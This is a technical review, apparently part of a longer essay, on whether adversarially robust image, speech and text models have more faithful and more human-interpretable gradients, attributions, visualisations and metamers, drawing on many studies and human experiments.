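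The score for matching a template is the dot product of the image and the template, so its gradient with respect to the image is the template. People can therefore recognise the gradient if they can recognise the template. But a network with recognisable gradients can still fail completely under attack.

This is a fair objection to the claim that recognisable gradients guarantee robustness, but it doesn't show that they contribute nothing. The allowed change of 0.3 is nearly ten times the 8/255 that Ganz and colleagues used on photographs. Satkiewicz gives no results for the network without its protective layer under smaller changes, where it might still be more robust than an ordinary network. He also judged for himself that the templates are interpretable, and the task has only two classes.

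### Changing the gradients and nothing else

In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), Srinivas and Fleuret argue that a model's gradients can change while its predictions stay the same. Adding the same function *h*(*x*) to every class score leaves the loss and the predictions unchanged, as the comparison with energy-based models showed, but it changes the gradient of each score by ∇*h*.

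Suppose a standard network is easy to fool, and we add *h*(*x*) = ½*c*‖*x*‖² to every class score, where *x* is the input photograph. This adds *cx* to the gradient of each score, so if *c* is large enough, every gradient looks like the photograph. Because all the scores change by the same amount, the network's answers stay the same, and the same adversarial examples still fool it. Recognisable score gradients are therefore not enough to make a network robust.

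The trick does not affect the loss gradients that Tsipras and colleagues displayed, because it leaves the loss unchanged. It is also unlikely to explain Ganz and colleagues' results. They trained the gradients for all classes at once, each towards a different target, and adding one shared function cannot align every gradient with its target. If every score's gradient lay along its own target, the difference between any two gradients would lie in the plane of their targets. Adding a shared function cannot alter that difference, which determines, for small changes to an image, how far the image is from the boundary between the two classes. Ganz and colleagues' objective therefore affects the part of the gradients that controls robustness as well as their appearance.

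## Do clearer explanations of robust models tell us more about them?

Srinivas and Fleuret deliberately changed how a network's gradients look. If the measurement explanation is right, robust training has a similar side effect, and robust networks score higher on interpretability tests because of how the tests work.

### Visualisation as a kind of attack

Boychev writes feature visualisation and adversarial attacks in nearly the same form. An adversary looks for the small change δ that most increases the loss of a classifier *F*. A researcher who visualises coordinate *t* of a representation *R* looks for the change that most increases that coordinate:

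$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} L(F(x+\delta),y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\delta}\,R(x+\delta)_t .$$

An adversary and a researcher visualising a feature both follow the gradient to change the image in whatever way raises the chosen quantity fastest, though the researcher usually allows a much larger change. In a standard network, the fastest way is often to add a faint pattern, so the visualisation fills with the same kind of noise as an adversarial example.

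Suppose a unit in a standard network responds to an ear with weight 1 and to a faint speckle with weight 3. Across ordinary photographs, the ear's strength has a standard deviation of 10 and the speckle's has 0.1, and the two vary independently. The ear contributes a variance of (1 × 10)² = 100 to the unit's response and the speckle contributes (3 × 0.1)² = 0.09, so the ear accounts for 99.9% of the variation. The photographs that excite the unit most would therefore show ears. But a visualisation made by following the gradient adds three units of speckle for every unit of ear, so speckle makes up 90% of the squared length of the change, and the result looks like noise.

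Robust training lowers the speckle's weight because an adversary can easily add speckle. If the weight falls to zero, the visualisation becomes clear and shows only an ear, but the unit responds to ordinary photographs almost exactly as before. The unit was just as meaningful in the standard network, but the visualisation didn't show this.

Robust training in effect builds into the network the preference for natural-looking images that researchers otherwise add to the search.

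The example assumes that the speckle hardly matters on ordinary photographs. If its standard deviation were 3, it would account for 45% of the variation, and removing it would change what the unit does. Ilyas and colleagues' wrong-label experiment showed that faint patterns help to classify real photographs. At least some of the improvement in visualisations therefore probably reflects a real change in the network, though a visualisation alone can't show how much.

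In an extreme case, a visualisation can be unrelated to how a network processes photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) describes "fooling circuits", which someone can add to a network to make its visualisations show any chosen picture, such as the Mona Lisa, without changing its ImageNet accuracy. Someone has to add these circuits deliberately, so they are not evidence that robust training also makes visualisations misleading.

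The survey *Interpretable Deep Learning* (2021) suggests that robustness and gradient-based explanations may be linked simply because attacks and explanations both depend on the input gradient.

### Clear maps and faithful maps

An attribution map is faithful if it correctly shows which parts of the input the network's answer depends on. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) warn in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* that a map can look clear without being faithful. One of their examples is guided backpropagation, which discards negative values at every layer while computing the gradient. It produces sharp maps, but Kim and colleagues cite a proof that it partly reconstructs the input image regardless of what the network decides.

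In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for such methods. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, either in a single layer or in successive layers until no trained weights remained, and compared the maps before and after. For a linear function *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, the gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so it changes whenever the weights do. A map that stays the same cannot describe what the network has learned. In the second test, they compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels.

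Guided backpropagation failed because its maps did not depend on the weights or the training data, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) note in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* that plain input gradients passed. Input gradients give noisier maps than guided backpropagation, so a map's sharpness alone does not show whether the method tracks the network. Adebayo and colleagues also pointed out that an edge detector's output can look like a coherent explanation, though it has nothing to do with any classifier's decision.

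*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the earlier conclusion about guided backpropagation, reporting that the result of the random-weights test depends on the data. On images with several objects, only one of which determines the label, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both pass. This may justify using the method for some tasks, but it doesn't justify judging maps by how they look. The tests also compare explanation methods, so they can't establish whether a robust network's gradients are more faithful than a standard network's.

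### Why robust attributions are sparse

Researchers often count it in an attribution's favour if it is sparse, meaning that a few pixels receive most of the score. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, show why ℓ∞ training produces sparse attributions in a one-layer model. If the ordinary loss is *g*(−*y***w**<sup>⊤</sup>*x*), where *g* is an increasing function, the worst change of up to ε per input raises it to

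$$g\big(\varepsilon\lVert\mathbf w\rVert_1-y\,\mathbf w^{\top}x\big),$$

where ‖**w**‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Every weight therefore costs the model something, and a weight on a feature that barely predicts the label costs more than it gains. Chalasani and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a training step on average shrinks the weights of features whose average agreement with the label is below ε. In Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task, the weak coordinates have an agreement of 0.03 and the adversary's limit is 0.06, so their weights shrink.

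Chalasani and colleagues then measured sparsity in trained models with the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when attribution scores are more concentrated. They computed the scores with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the input, then multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the index by 0.081 and lowered accuracy by 0.57 percentage points. An ordinary penalty on ‖**w**‖₁ raised the index by only 0.022 and lowered accuracy by 1.51 points. On two tabular datasets, where they trained one-layer models, the penalty did about as well as adversarial training.

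In a one-layer model, sparser attributions mean that the model uses fewer inputs, but this isn't guaranteed in a deep network. An attribution that put its entire score on one arbitrary pixel would be as sparse as possible, yet uninformative. If a network's answer depends on a thousand pixels, a faithful attribution has to include them all.

In a theoretical study from October 2026, *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues trace the sparsity to the choice of perturbation set. They analyse networks with one hidden layer and an objective closely related to adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and the permitted change shrinks at suitable rates, training selects, from the most accurate classifiers possible, one with a low combination of complexity and average gradient size. With ℓ∞ perturbations, gradient size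 is measured by the sum of absolute values. The gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same Euclidean length, but their absolute values add up to 1 and 1.42, so ℓ∞ training favours the first. ℓ2 training would favour neither. This fits the pictures in Kim and colleagues' study, where ℓ∞ training gave very sparse, broken-up gradients and ℓ2 training gave smoother, less sparse ones.

Attributions also score well if they stay the same when the input changes slightly, but this test overlaps with the training objective. Chalasani and colleagues prove that, for their one-layer models, adding a penalty for unstable integrated gradients to the ordinary loss gives exactly the adversarial training loss. Measuring the stability of such a model's attributions is therefore close to measuring its robustness again.

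Results for deep networks are less consistent. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training raised the Gini index of plain gradients from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. The maps also became steadier under random input noise. But on CIFAR-10, a measure that compares changes in the explanation with changes in the output worsened from 2.33 to 2.55 (lower is better). This may be partly because a robust network's outputs change less by design, so an equally steady explanation would get a worse score.

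### Gradients and the nearest decision boundary

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) argue in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* that the gradients of robust models contain more accurate information. "Normal" in the title means perpendicular. A linear classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary, and its gradient is perpendicular to that boundary everywhere. Wang and colleagues regard this direction as the only faithful explanation of the classifier's decision, because no other direction describes where the boundary lies.

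A network with ReLU units divides the input space into many small regions and computes a different linear function in each. The gradient at an image describes only the function in that image's region. If the nearest piece of the decision boundary lies in another region, the gradient may be perpendicular to a boundary that would exist only if the local linear function continued beyond its region.

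Let *x*′ be the nearest point on the boundary and **n** the gradient there, which is perpendicular to the boundary. If the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance around *x*, then

$$\lVert\mathbf n-\nabla f(x)\rVert\le\lambda\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

Wang and colleagues argue that robust networks have smoother boundaries and steadier gradients, and therefore a smaller λ. But robust training also moves the boundary further away, which makes the right-hand side larger. If the distance grows from 0.2 to 2, λ must fall more than tenfold for the guarantee to improve.

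They tested the prediction on ResNet-50 networks, using the closest adversarial example they could find as *x*′. On ImageNet, the average difference between the two gradients was 8.48 for the standard network and 0.41 for one trained against changes of Euclidean length 3. Smaller gradients alone could explain a drop this large, because the measure is the plain distance between two vectors and robust training shrinks gradients. If every gradient shrank to a twentieth of its size without changing direction, the difference would fall from 8.48 to 0.42. The angle between the gradients would have been a better measure.

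Wang and colleagues also designed an attribution method, boundary-based integrated gradients, that uses nearby boundaries directly. It follows the line to the image from the nearest adversarial example rather than from a black image. They scored several methods on 1,500 photographs, using boxes that people had drawn around the objects. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Measure | Plain gradient, standard | Plain gradient, robust | Integrated gradients, standard | Integrated gradients, robust | Boundary-based, standard |
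|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between positive scores and the box | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Share of the total score inside the box | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Share of scores inside the box that are positive | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.87 |

Robust training puts more of the score on the object but doesn't improve the overlap. In the bottom row, changing the attribution method on the unaltered standard network helps far more than robust training does. Some of the apparent obscurity must therefore come from the method, which supports the measurement explanation. In the middle row, robust training helps more than changing the method, so a better method doesn't account for the whole difference.

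The boxes mark where people see the object, but the network may have used other parts of the image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes this objection to such scores in general. If a classifier recognised zebras by the grassland around them, a faithful map of it would score badly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the boxes are imperfect and that their analysis does not cover feature visualisation.

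### Removing pixels and retraining

Researchers can test an attribution's faithfulness without human judgement by removing the pixels it ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the network's accuracy should fall. But accuracy may also fall because the network has never seen images with holes in them, so researchers usually train a new network on the altered images.

Kim and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images, starting with those that a network's gradients marked as most important. They trained three new networks at each level and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing random pixels. They also ran the reverse test, removing the least important pixels first, which should lower accuracy only slightly. In both tests, gradients generally scored better when the networks had been trained against stronger attacks. The exception was the plain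 gradient of ℓ2-trained networks in the reverse test.

The same gradient faithfulness scores fell almost steadily as the original networks' accuracy rose.

Shah and colleagues compare the top and bottom of the ranking directly. They make one copy of the data that keeps only the *k*% of pixels with the largest gradients and another that keeps only the *k*% with the smallest, and black out the rest. They then train new networks on each copy. The score is the accuracy from the first copy minus the accuracy from the second, so accuracies of 60% and 45% would give +15 points. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the lowest-ranked pixels predict the label better than the highest-ranked ones.

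| Dataset and network | Standard gradients | Robust gradients |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, small fully connected network | Positive | Positive, by about 10 to 30 points more at *k* = 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small fully connected network | About as good as random for most *k* | Positive |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Negative below *k* = 40% | Mostly positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad classes), ResNet-18 | Negative below *k* = 40% | Mostly positive |

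On all four datasets, training against larger perturbations increased the size of the score. These results are the best evidence from ordinary image datasets that robust gradients are more faithful as well as clearer.

They are still indirect, because the new networks show which pixels contain information about the label, and the original network may have used different ones. The selection of pixels could also reveal the label. If a robust gradient follows the outline of a horse, the remaining pixels form the shape of a horse, and a new network could recognise that shape whatever colours the pixels have. This would favour robust networks, because their gradients follow outlines.

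### A task with a known answer

Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew which part of each image a network had to use to classify it. Each image consists of two blocks stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other contains a square pattern unrelated to the label. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the square pattern changed almost none of their answers.

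The standard networks' gradients nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. When Shah and colleagues put the digit at the top of every image, the standard networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit. They call the problem feature leakage, because the gradient for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images.

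A simpler version of the task shows how robust training can prevent this. An input has ten coordinates. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label (+1 or −1), and the other nine coordinates are zero. A standard network can add up the first five, which always gives the right answer and produces an equal gradient on all five. Shah and colleagues prove that a very wide standard network with one hidden layer can have such an evenly spread gradient.

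An adversary who can move every coordinate by 0.35 can flip the sign of this sum, taking it from 1 to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75. A network can resist by ignoring any value between −0.35 and 0.35 and moving all other values 0.35 closer to zero before adding them. Its score is then 0.65 on the unchanged input and 0.30 under the attack, which still has the right sign. Its gradient is now non-zero only at the coordinate that holds the label. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, adversarially trained networks likewise highlighted only that coordinate.

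The standard network's gradient correctly measures sensitivity, since a small change at an empty coordinate would change the sum. It misleads only when someone reads it as a map of what produced the answer. In this task, robust training makes that reading accurate, even though both networks give the same answers on unchanged inputs. This counts against a version of the measurement explanation in which robust maps are merely prettier. But the map shows only where the digit is, which doesn't explain how the network tells a 0 from a 1.

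### Has newer work confirmed the gain in faithfulness?

The 2026 studies described above mainly confirm that robust attributions are sparser. Bhusal and colleagues also measured faithfulness, but their main claim about faithfulness is that an extra smoothing step during adversarial training does not reduce it. Lunk and colleagues' theorem is about the size of gradients and would hold even if the gradients did not show what a network used.

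*Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of image classifiers for vehicles, offers a little direct evidence that robust networks have more faithful gradients. On LISA, a traffic-sign dataset, removing the pixels with the largest plain gradients reduced an adversarially trained ResNet's accuracy faster than that of the other networks, especially until half the pixels were gone. By that test its gradients were more faithful, although its maps looked noisy. The result covers only one architecture and one dataset, and a robust network might also lose accuracy faster whichever pixels are removed. The main evidence for greater faithfulness still comes from the retraining tests of 2019 and 2021 and from BlockMNIST.

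## Do people recognise and predict what robust models represent?

The retraining tests and BlockMNIST suggest that robust gradients can be more faithful, but they did not test whether people can learn anything from a gradient. Studies with human subjects test understanding more directly, though most test recognition (naming what an image or sound contains) and few test prediction (saying how a network, or one of its units, will respond to an input). Someone may clearly see stripes in a unit's visualisation without knowing whether the unit will respond to a zebra, a fence or a striped shirt.

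### Predicting what excites a unit

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports the largest test of whether people can predict what excites a unit. In each trial, a participant sees nine images that strongly excite a unit and nine that excite it least, then decides which of two new photographs excites it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The reference images are photographs in one condition and feature visualisations in the other.

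Zimmermann and colleagues recruited over 1,900 people online and collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. About 76,000 responses passed their quality checks. For each network and condition, 63 people completed 40 trials each, which gave 30 judgements per unit. The nine networks included an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and its standard counterpart.

With visualisations as references, people did substantially and significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one. They also did better on it than on every other network in that condition except GoogLeNet. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on all nine networks, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. If people either know the answer or guess, a score of 80% means that they know it in 60% of trials and guess correctly in half of the rest.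 Photographs helped people more than visualisations did for every network tested with both, including the robust one.

According to the measurement explanation, robust training only cleans up a unit's visualisation, as in the earlier example of ears and speckle. It should therefore help people predict the unit's responses from the visualisation but not from photographs.

The photograph condition could also miss a real improvement. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the photographs that most excite a feather detector would probably show birds. A participant can match one bird to nine others without discovering that the unit responds to feathers. If robust training made the unit respond to feathers more cleanly, the score might not change. The comparison also included only one robust network, and a lack of significant differences does not show that the networks are equal.

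The task was also deliberately easy, because both photographs came from the extremes of the unit's responses. When Zimmermann and colleagues took the photograph that activated the unit more strongly from around the 99th percentile instead, accuracy dropped sharply, and with visualisations it fell almost to chance. They tried this only on the standard ResNet-50 and a CLIP ResNet-50, not on a robust model, so the advantage of robust visualisations might also disappear on harder trials.

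The result is also weak evidence against one version of the superposition explanation. If robust training reduced overlap between features and so gave each neuron a clearer meaning, people should find individual units easier to predict from photographs. The evidence is weak because features can be separate without corresponding to individual neurons, and this experiment tests only individual units.

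### Replacing the participants with software

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, therefore replaced the participants with a program. It chooses the photograph with the smaller LPIPS distance to its closest match among the nine exciting images. The program predicted people's choices best in the early layers of a ResNet-50, scoring up to 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Klindt and colleagues also clustered activations to find directions, which were easier to interpret than single neurons according to a related automatic measure. Tests of single neurons may therefore miss some of what people could understand.

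*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced a score that needs no human participants and correlates well with the existing human results. According to the project's companion page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the score reproduces the ranking of networks in the 2023 data. Researchers could use such a score to compare many matched pairs of robust and standard networks, but they would first have to check it against people's answers on several robust networks, because the 2023 data include only one. A score based on image similarity could also share the weakness of the photograph condition and give a high score to a unit merely because the photographs that most strongly activate it look alike.

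### Inputs that a model cannot tell apart

Metamers are physically different inputs that a system represents in the same way. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) used them to find which differences a network ignores. The procedure is nearly the same as Engstrom and colleagues' representation inversion, but it starts from random noise and can match a photograph or sound at any stage of the network. Every later stage then matches too, so the network gives both inputs the same label.

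Engstrom and colleagues judged their pictures by eye, whereas Feather and colleagues asked people to classify the metamers.

The metamer test checks the converse of adversarial robustness. Robustness requires a network to treat two inputs alike if people can hardly tell them apart, while the metamer test checks whether people put two inputs in the same class if the network represents them alike. A network could be robust and still fail the metamer test, as Tramèr and colleagues' digit classifiers did when their output stayed the same after changes that turned one digit into another.

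In the image experiments, about 20 people per experiment chose among 16 categories, so chance was 6.25%. Metamers from the late stages of ten standard networks were nearly unrecognisable. Metamers from five adversarially trained networks, which used the ResNet-50 and AlexNet architectures, were significantly more recognisable in every case. They were still harder to recognise than natural images, and Feather and colleagues warn that people can beat chance on badly distorted images when they have only 16 options.

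In one of two controls, training on random perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones did not produce the benefit. This seems compatible with Kaur and colleagues' pictures from networks trained on noise, because their noise was far larger. Even at their weakest setting, σ = 0.25, noise on a 224-by-224 colour image has a typical length of about 97, while adversarial perturbations for such images are usually a few units long.

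In the other control, Feather and colleagues added a preference for smooth images when they generated metamers from a standard AlexNet. People recognised these metamers more often, but not as often as those from an adversarially trained network. So robust training does more than introduce a preference for smooth images.

### The same test with speech

Feather and colleagues repeated the experiment with two networks that recognise spoken words. Both networks first convert the sound wave into a cochleagram, which records how strong the sound is in each frequency band over time, roughly as the inner ear does. In each experiment, twenty people listened to two-second clips and chose the word in the middle of each clip from 793 options, so chance accuracy was 0.13%.

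Late-stage metamers from the standard networks sounded like noise. Adversarial training with changes to the sound wave made metamers significantly more recognisable in four of five comparisons. Adversarial training with changes to the cochleagram helped more in both networks, and random changes again did not help as much. Many late-stage metamers were still unrecognisable.

The cochleagram's advantage fits the perturbation-choice explanation, because distances between cochleagrams should match human hearing better than distances between raw sound waves. But perturbation sizes are hard to compare across the two spaces, so the perturbations used in training may also have differed in strength.

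### More robust does not mean more recognisable

If robustness itself makes metamers recognisable, more robust networks should have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 visual networks, robustness and recognisability were correlated at 0.73, but most of this correlation came from the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. The speech networks followed a similar pattern.

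Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust and more robust than the original. One, LowpassAlexNet, blurs its internal maps before reducing their resolution. The other, VOneAlexNet, starts with fixed filters modelled on the brain's primary visual cortex and adds noise to their responses during training. LowpassAlexNet's metamers were much more recognisable than VOneAlexNet's, mainly at intermediate stages.

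Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training other than robustness itself makes metamers recognisable. The comparison of the two AlexNets is good evidence that equally robust networks can differ in how recognisable their metamers are. The correlation of 0.31 is weaker evidence, because a sample of 25 networks is too small to rule out a moderate relationship. The correlation could also be low if recognisability rises and then falls with stronger training, as the gradients' similarity to the data did in Srinivas and colleagues' experiments.

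Adversarial training seems to remove behaviour peculiar to one network. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier for both people and other networks to recognise, and across all the models, human recognition of the metamers rose with recognition by other networks. This agrees with the finding that robust networks share more of their representations.

The way metamers are generated may still favour robust networks. Many different images can match the same activations, and the gradient determines which one the search finds. A robust network's gradient could lead to a recognisable metamer even if many unrecognisable ones exist. Nanda and colleagues' worst-case search supports this concern, because it found large differences even between robust networks.

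### Small changes that alter what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether people respond to image changes designed with a robust network. They altered photographs to make a ResNet-50 choose either any wrong category or a particular one, while limiting the Euclidean length of the change. They recruited 119 people online, showed each picture for a fifth of a second, and asked which of nine animal categories it belonged to. Random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

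Gaziv and colleagues mainly limited their image changes to a length of 30. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130, and random changes of length 30 do not affect what people see. When the changes were designed with a network trained to withstand changes of length 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the changes were aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time. Designing the changes with a standard network had almost no effect on people, and the same was true of blending in a photograph of the target category within the same limit.

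The patterns in a robust network's gradients change what people report, even though no human answers were used to design them. However, people typically needed about twice as large a change as a second robust network did to show the same disruption, so the match between people and the network was incomplete.

The network was trained to ignore changes of up to 3, but people recognised its changes at ten times that length. The perturbation set does not determine how the network responds to these longer changes, so some of the meaning must come from the data or the network.

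Networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations were significantly worse at steering people towards a chosen category than those trained against ℓ2 perturbations. Training against larger perturbations helped only up to a point. The ℓ2 network trained with perturbations of size 3 shifted people's answers more efficiently than those trained with sizes 1 and 10.

All the networks in the main experiments were ResNet-50s. Pooled answers can also hide differences between viewers. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) addresses this by generating images near networks' decision boundaries, where different people may see different things.

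### Simpler units

In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared standard and robust versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. They found that the robust versions contained fewer units for dogs, faces and other things people name, despite producing recognisable pictures. They used software instead of human subjects to label the units.

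The software, Network Dissection, compares the region where a unit is active with regions that people have marked as showing one of about 1,400 concepts. For each concept, the score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. The software labels each unit with its highest-scoring concept.

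In GoogLeNet, adversarial training increased the number of colour detectors by 102% and texture detectors by 34%, and reduced object detectors by 20% and part detectors by 26%. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer dog detectors and 40 more sky detectors than the standard one. Robust units also matched fewer concepts on average (22.43 against 26.07), but this count includes any concept with an overlap score of at least 0.01. Two regions of 100 pixels each reach that score if they share two pixels, so the count is a poor measure of how many meanings a unit has.

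The robust networks relied more on shape than the standard ones did when classifying images, even though they had more texture detectors. Chen and colleagues tested both on images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When the networks chose either the shape's class or the texture's, the robust ones chose the shape's about 67% of the time and the standard ones about 25%.

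To see how this could happen, Chen and colleagues switched off units one at a time. In the robust AlexNet, units labelled as texture detectors mattered about equally for recognising shapes and textures. They conclude that a single label does not fully describe what a unit does. For example, a "striped" unit might also help detect the edges that form an outline.

### Is simpler more semantic?

Simpler units could make a network easier to read, since a unit that responds to red is easy to name. But semantic structure usually means more than having easily named units. If a robust network has fewer dog detectors, a person has to work out how it combines colours, edges and textures to recognise a dog, so the whole network may take longer to explain even if each unit is clearer. The robust GoogLeNet's accuracy also fell from 69.8% to 43.6%, so it may have lost some object detectors simply because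 it recognised fewer objects.

Zimmermann and colleagues expected units that respond to few images to be easier to understand, but in their experiment they found no meaningful relationship between how sparsely a unit was active and how well people predicted its responses.

Chen and colleagues examined a ResNet-50 trained on images with scrambled textures. Like robust networks, it had a strong shape bias, more colour and texture detectors, and fewer object detectors. Feather and colleagues tested networks trained on the same kind of images and found that their metamers were no more recognisable than those of standard networks. A shape bias and simpler units therefore do not seem to be enough to make a network's representations recognisable.

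### Recognition is not prediction

| Study and material | What people did | Chance | Robust networks compared with standard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues, photographs | Predicted which image excites a unit | 50% | No clear advantage |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, visualisations | Predicted which image excites a unit | 50% | Significantly better, but worse than with photographs |
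| Feather and colleagues, images | Recognised metamers | 6.25% | More recognisable, but short of natural images |
| Feather and colleagues, speech | Recognised metamers | 0.13% | Usually more recognisable, but often still not at late stages |
| Gaziv and colleagues | Recognised altered photographs | 11% | Far larger effect on people's answers |
| Chen and colleagues | Nothing (software labelled the units) | – | More colour and texture detectors, fewer object detectors |

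Robust networks have a much clearer advantage in tests of recognition than in tests of prediction, but people can score perfectly on recognition even when there is nothing to understand. Feather and colleagues point out that a model that simply copied its input would pass their test. Each metamer would look exactly like its original, but studying the model would teach people nothing about how to recognise a dog. Early stages of real networks pass partly because they also preserve most of the image.

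People can also predict which image will excite a unit without being able to say what the unit detects. In Zimmermann and colleagues' task, a participant could notice that all nine images that excite the unit are greenish, and correctly choose the greener photograph.

None of these studies asked people to predict a robust network's final answers, including its mistakes. Those answers might be easy to predict for Gaziv and colleagues' altered photographs, because people and robust networks often agreed about what the photographs showed, but these were designed to contain strong evidence for a category. On Reznik and colleagues' deliberately hard images, robust classifiers agreed with people much less often than people agreed with one another. How well someone could predict a robust network's answers therefore depends heavily on the images.

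## Does the link hold in language and audio models?

Almost all the evidence so far comes from images. If robustness makes features interpretable in general, the effect should also appear in language models, though researchers can't check for it there by viewing gradients as pictures.

### Why text is a hard case

A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but the smallest possible edit to a text adds, removes or replaces a whole token. Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, list two further difficulties: keeping the altered text plausible and readable, and preserving its original label.

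A language model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. Researchers usually apply adversarial training to these vectors instead of to the words, because vectors can change by any amount. In *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) studied what such perturbations mean by searching for the word that lay most nearly in the direction of each change. The results made little sense. In a sentence that wrongly used "practise" instead of "play", the perturbation of "practise" pointed most nearly towards a misspelling of "unfortunately".

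They then allowed only directions towards nearby real words. The perturbation of "practise" now pointed to "play", the correct word. In a positive review, the perturbation of "better" pointed to "worse". Both changes are easy to understand, but a reader would not ignore either, and each could change the correct label. A model trained to withstand the second change would learn to treat praise and criticism alike, much as Tramèr and colleagues' digit classifiers treated different digits alike. Other changes were true adversarial examples. Replacing "this" with "that" in a negative film review made the classifier label it positive.

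Restricting the perturbations to real words did not make the model less accurate. On IMDB film reviews, the error rate was 7.05% with standard training, 6.12% with unrestricted perturbations and 6.08% with restricted ones.

Typical perturbations are also too small to turn one word's embedding into another's. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and an adversary can move it by up to 0.1. Two embeddings with a cosine similarity of *c* are √(2 − 2*c*) apart, so the adversary can reach another word's embedding only if *c* is at least 0.995. Nearly every perturbed embedding therefore matches no real word, and replacing it with the nearest word's embedding would usually restore the original text.

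Text is an interesting test of the perturbation-choice explanation because people can't perceive changes to an embedding. They can look at the permitted changes to an image and confirm that these don't matter to them, but with text, the only human judgement in the perturbation set is that the words should stay the same. If training against embedding perturbations still made language models easier to understand, the human meaning of their features would probably have to come from something other than the choice of perturbations.

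### Aligning gradients that nobody can see

In *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2025) explain why training for perceptually aligned gradients does not carry over directly to language models. The gradient at one token lacks the context of the sentence, just as one pixel cannot show what a photograph depicts. A language model's possible outputs also include every token in its vocabulary, so aligning a separate gradient for each one would take too much computation.

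They therefore began with a small classification task. They kept the language model DistilBERT fixed and trained a classifier to sort its representations of product reviews into 12 classes, one for each combination of four languages and three star ratings. Following Ganz and colleagues' method, they trained it so that each class score's gradient would point towards the representation of a randomly chosen review from that class. This raised accuracy from 36.5% to 48.1% under the attack that harmed the standard classifier least, and from 8.9% to 25.7% under the attack that harmed it most.

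In another version, the target for every class's gradient was the input itself. This classifier did slightly worse than the standard one, with 28.3% and 8.0% under the same two attacks. That fits the earlier argument that giving every class the same gradient does not protect the boundaries between classes.

The comparison does not include accuracy on unattacked reviews, so part of the gain could come from a better classifier. It also provides little evidence about human understanding, because the gradients point from one representation to another and a person cannot recognise either. The experiment tests whether gradients that point towards a class help robustness. In images, that question is hard to separate from whether the gradients look like the class.

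### Two copies of GPT-2

The most detailed comparison of a standard and a robust language model is Elimadi's GPT-2 experiment from the first section. Both copies trained on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. For the robust copy, half the training loss came from perturbed embeddings. A ten-step search moved each token's embedding by up to 10% of the average embedding length, in whatever direction most damaged the model's next-token predictions.

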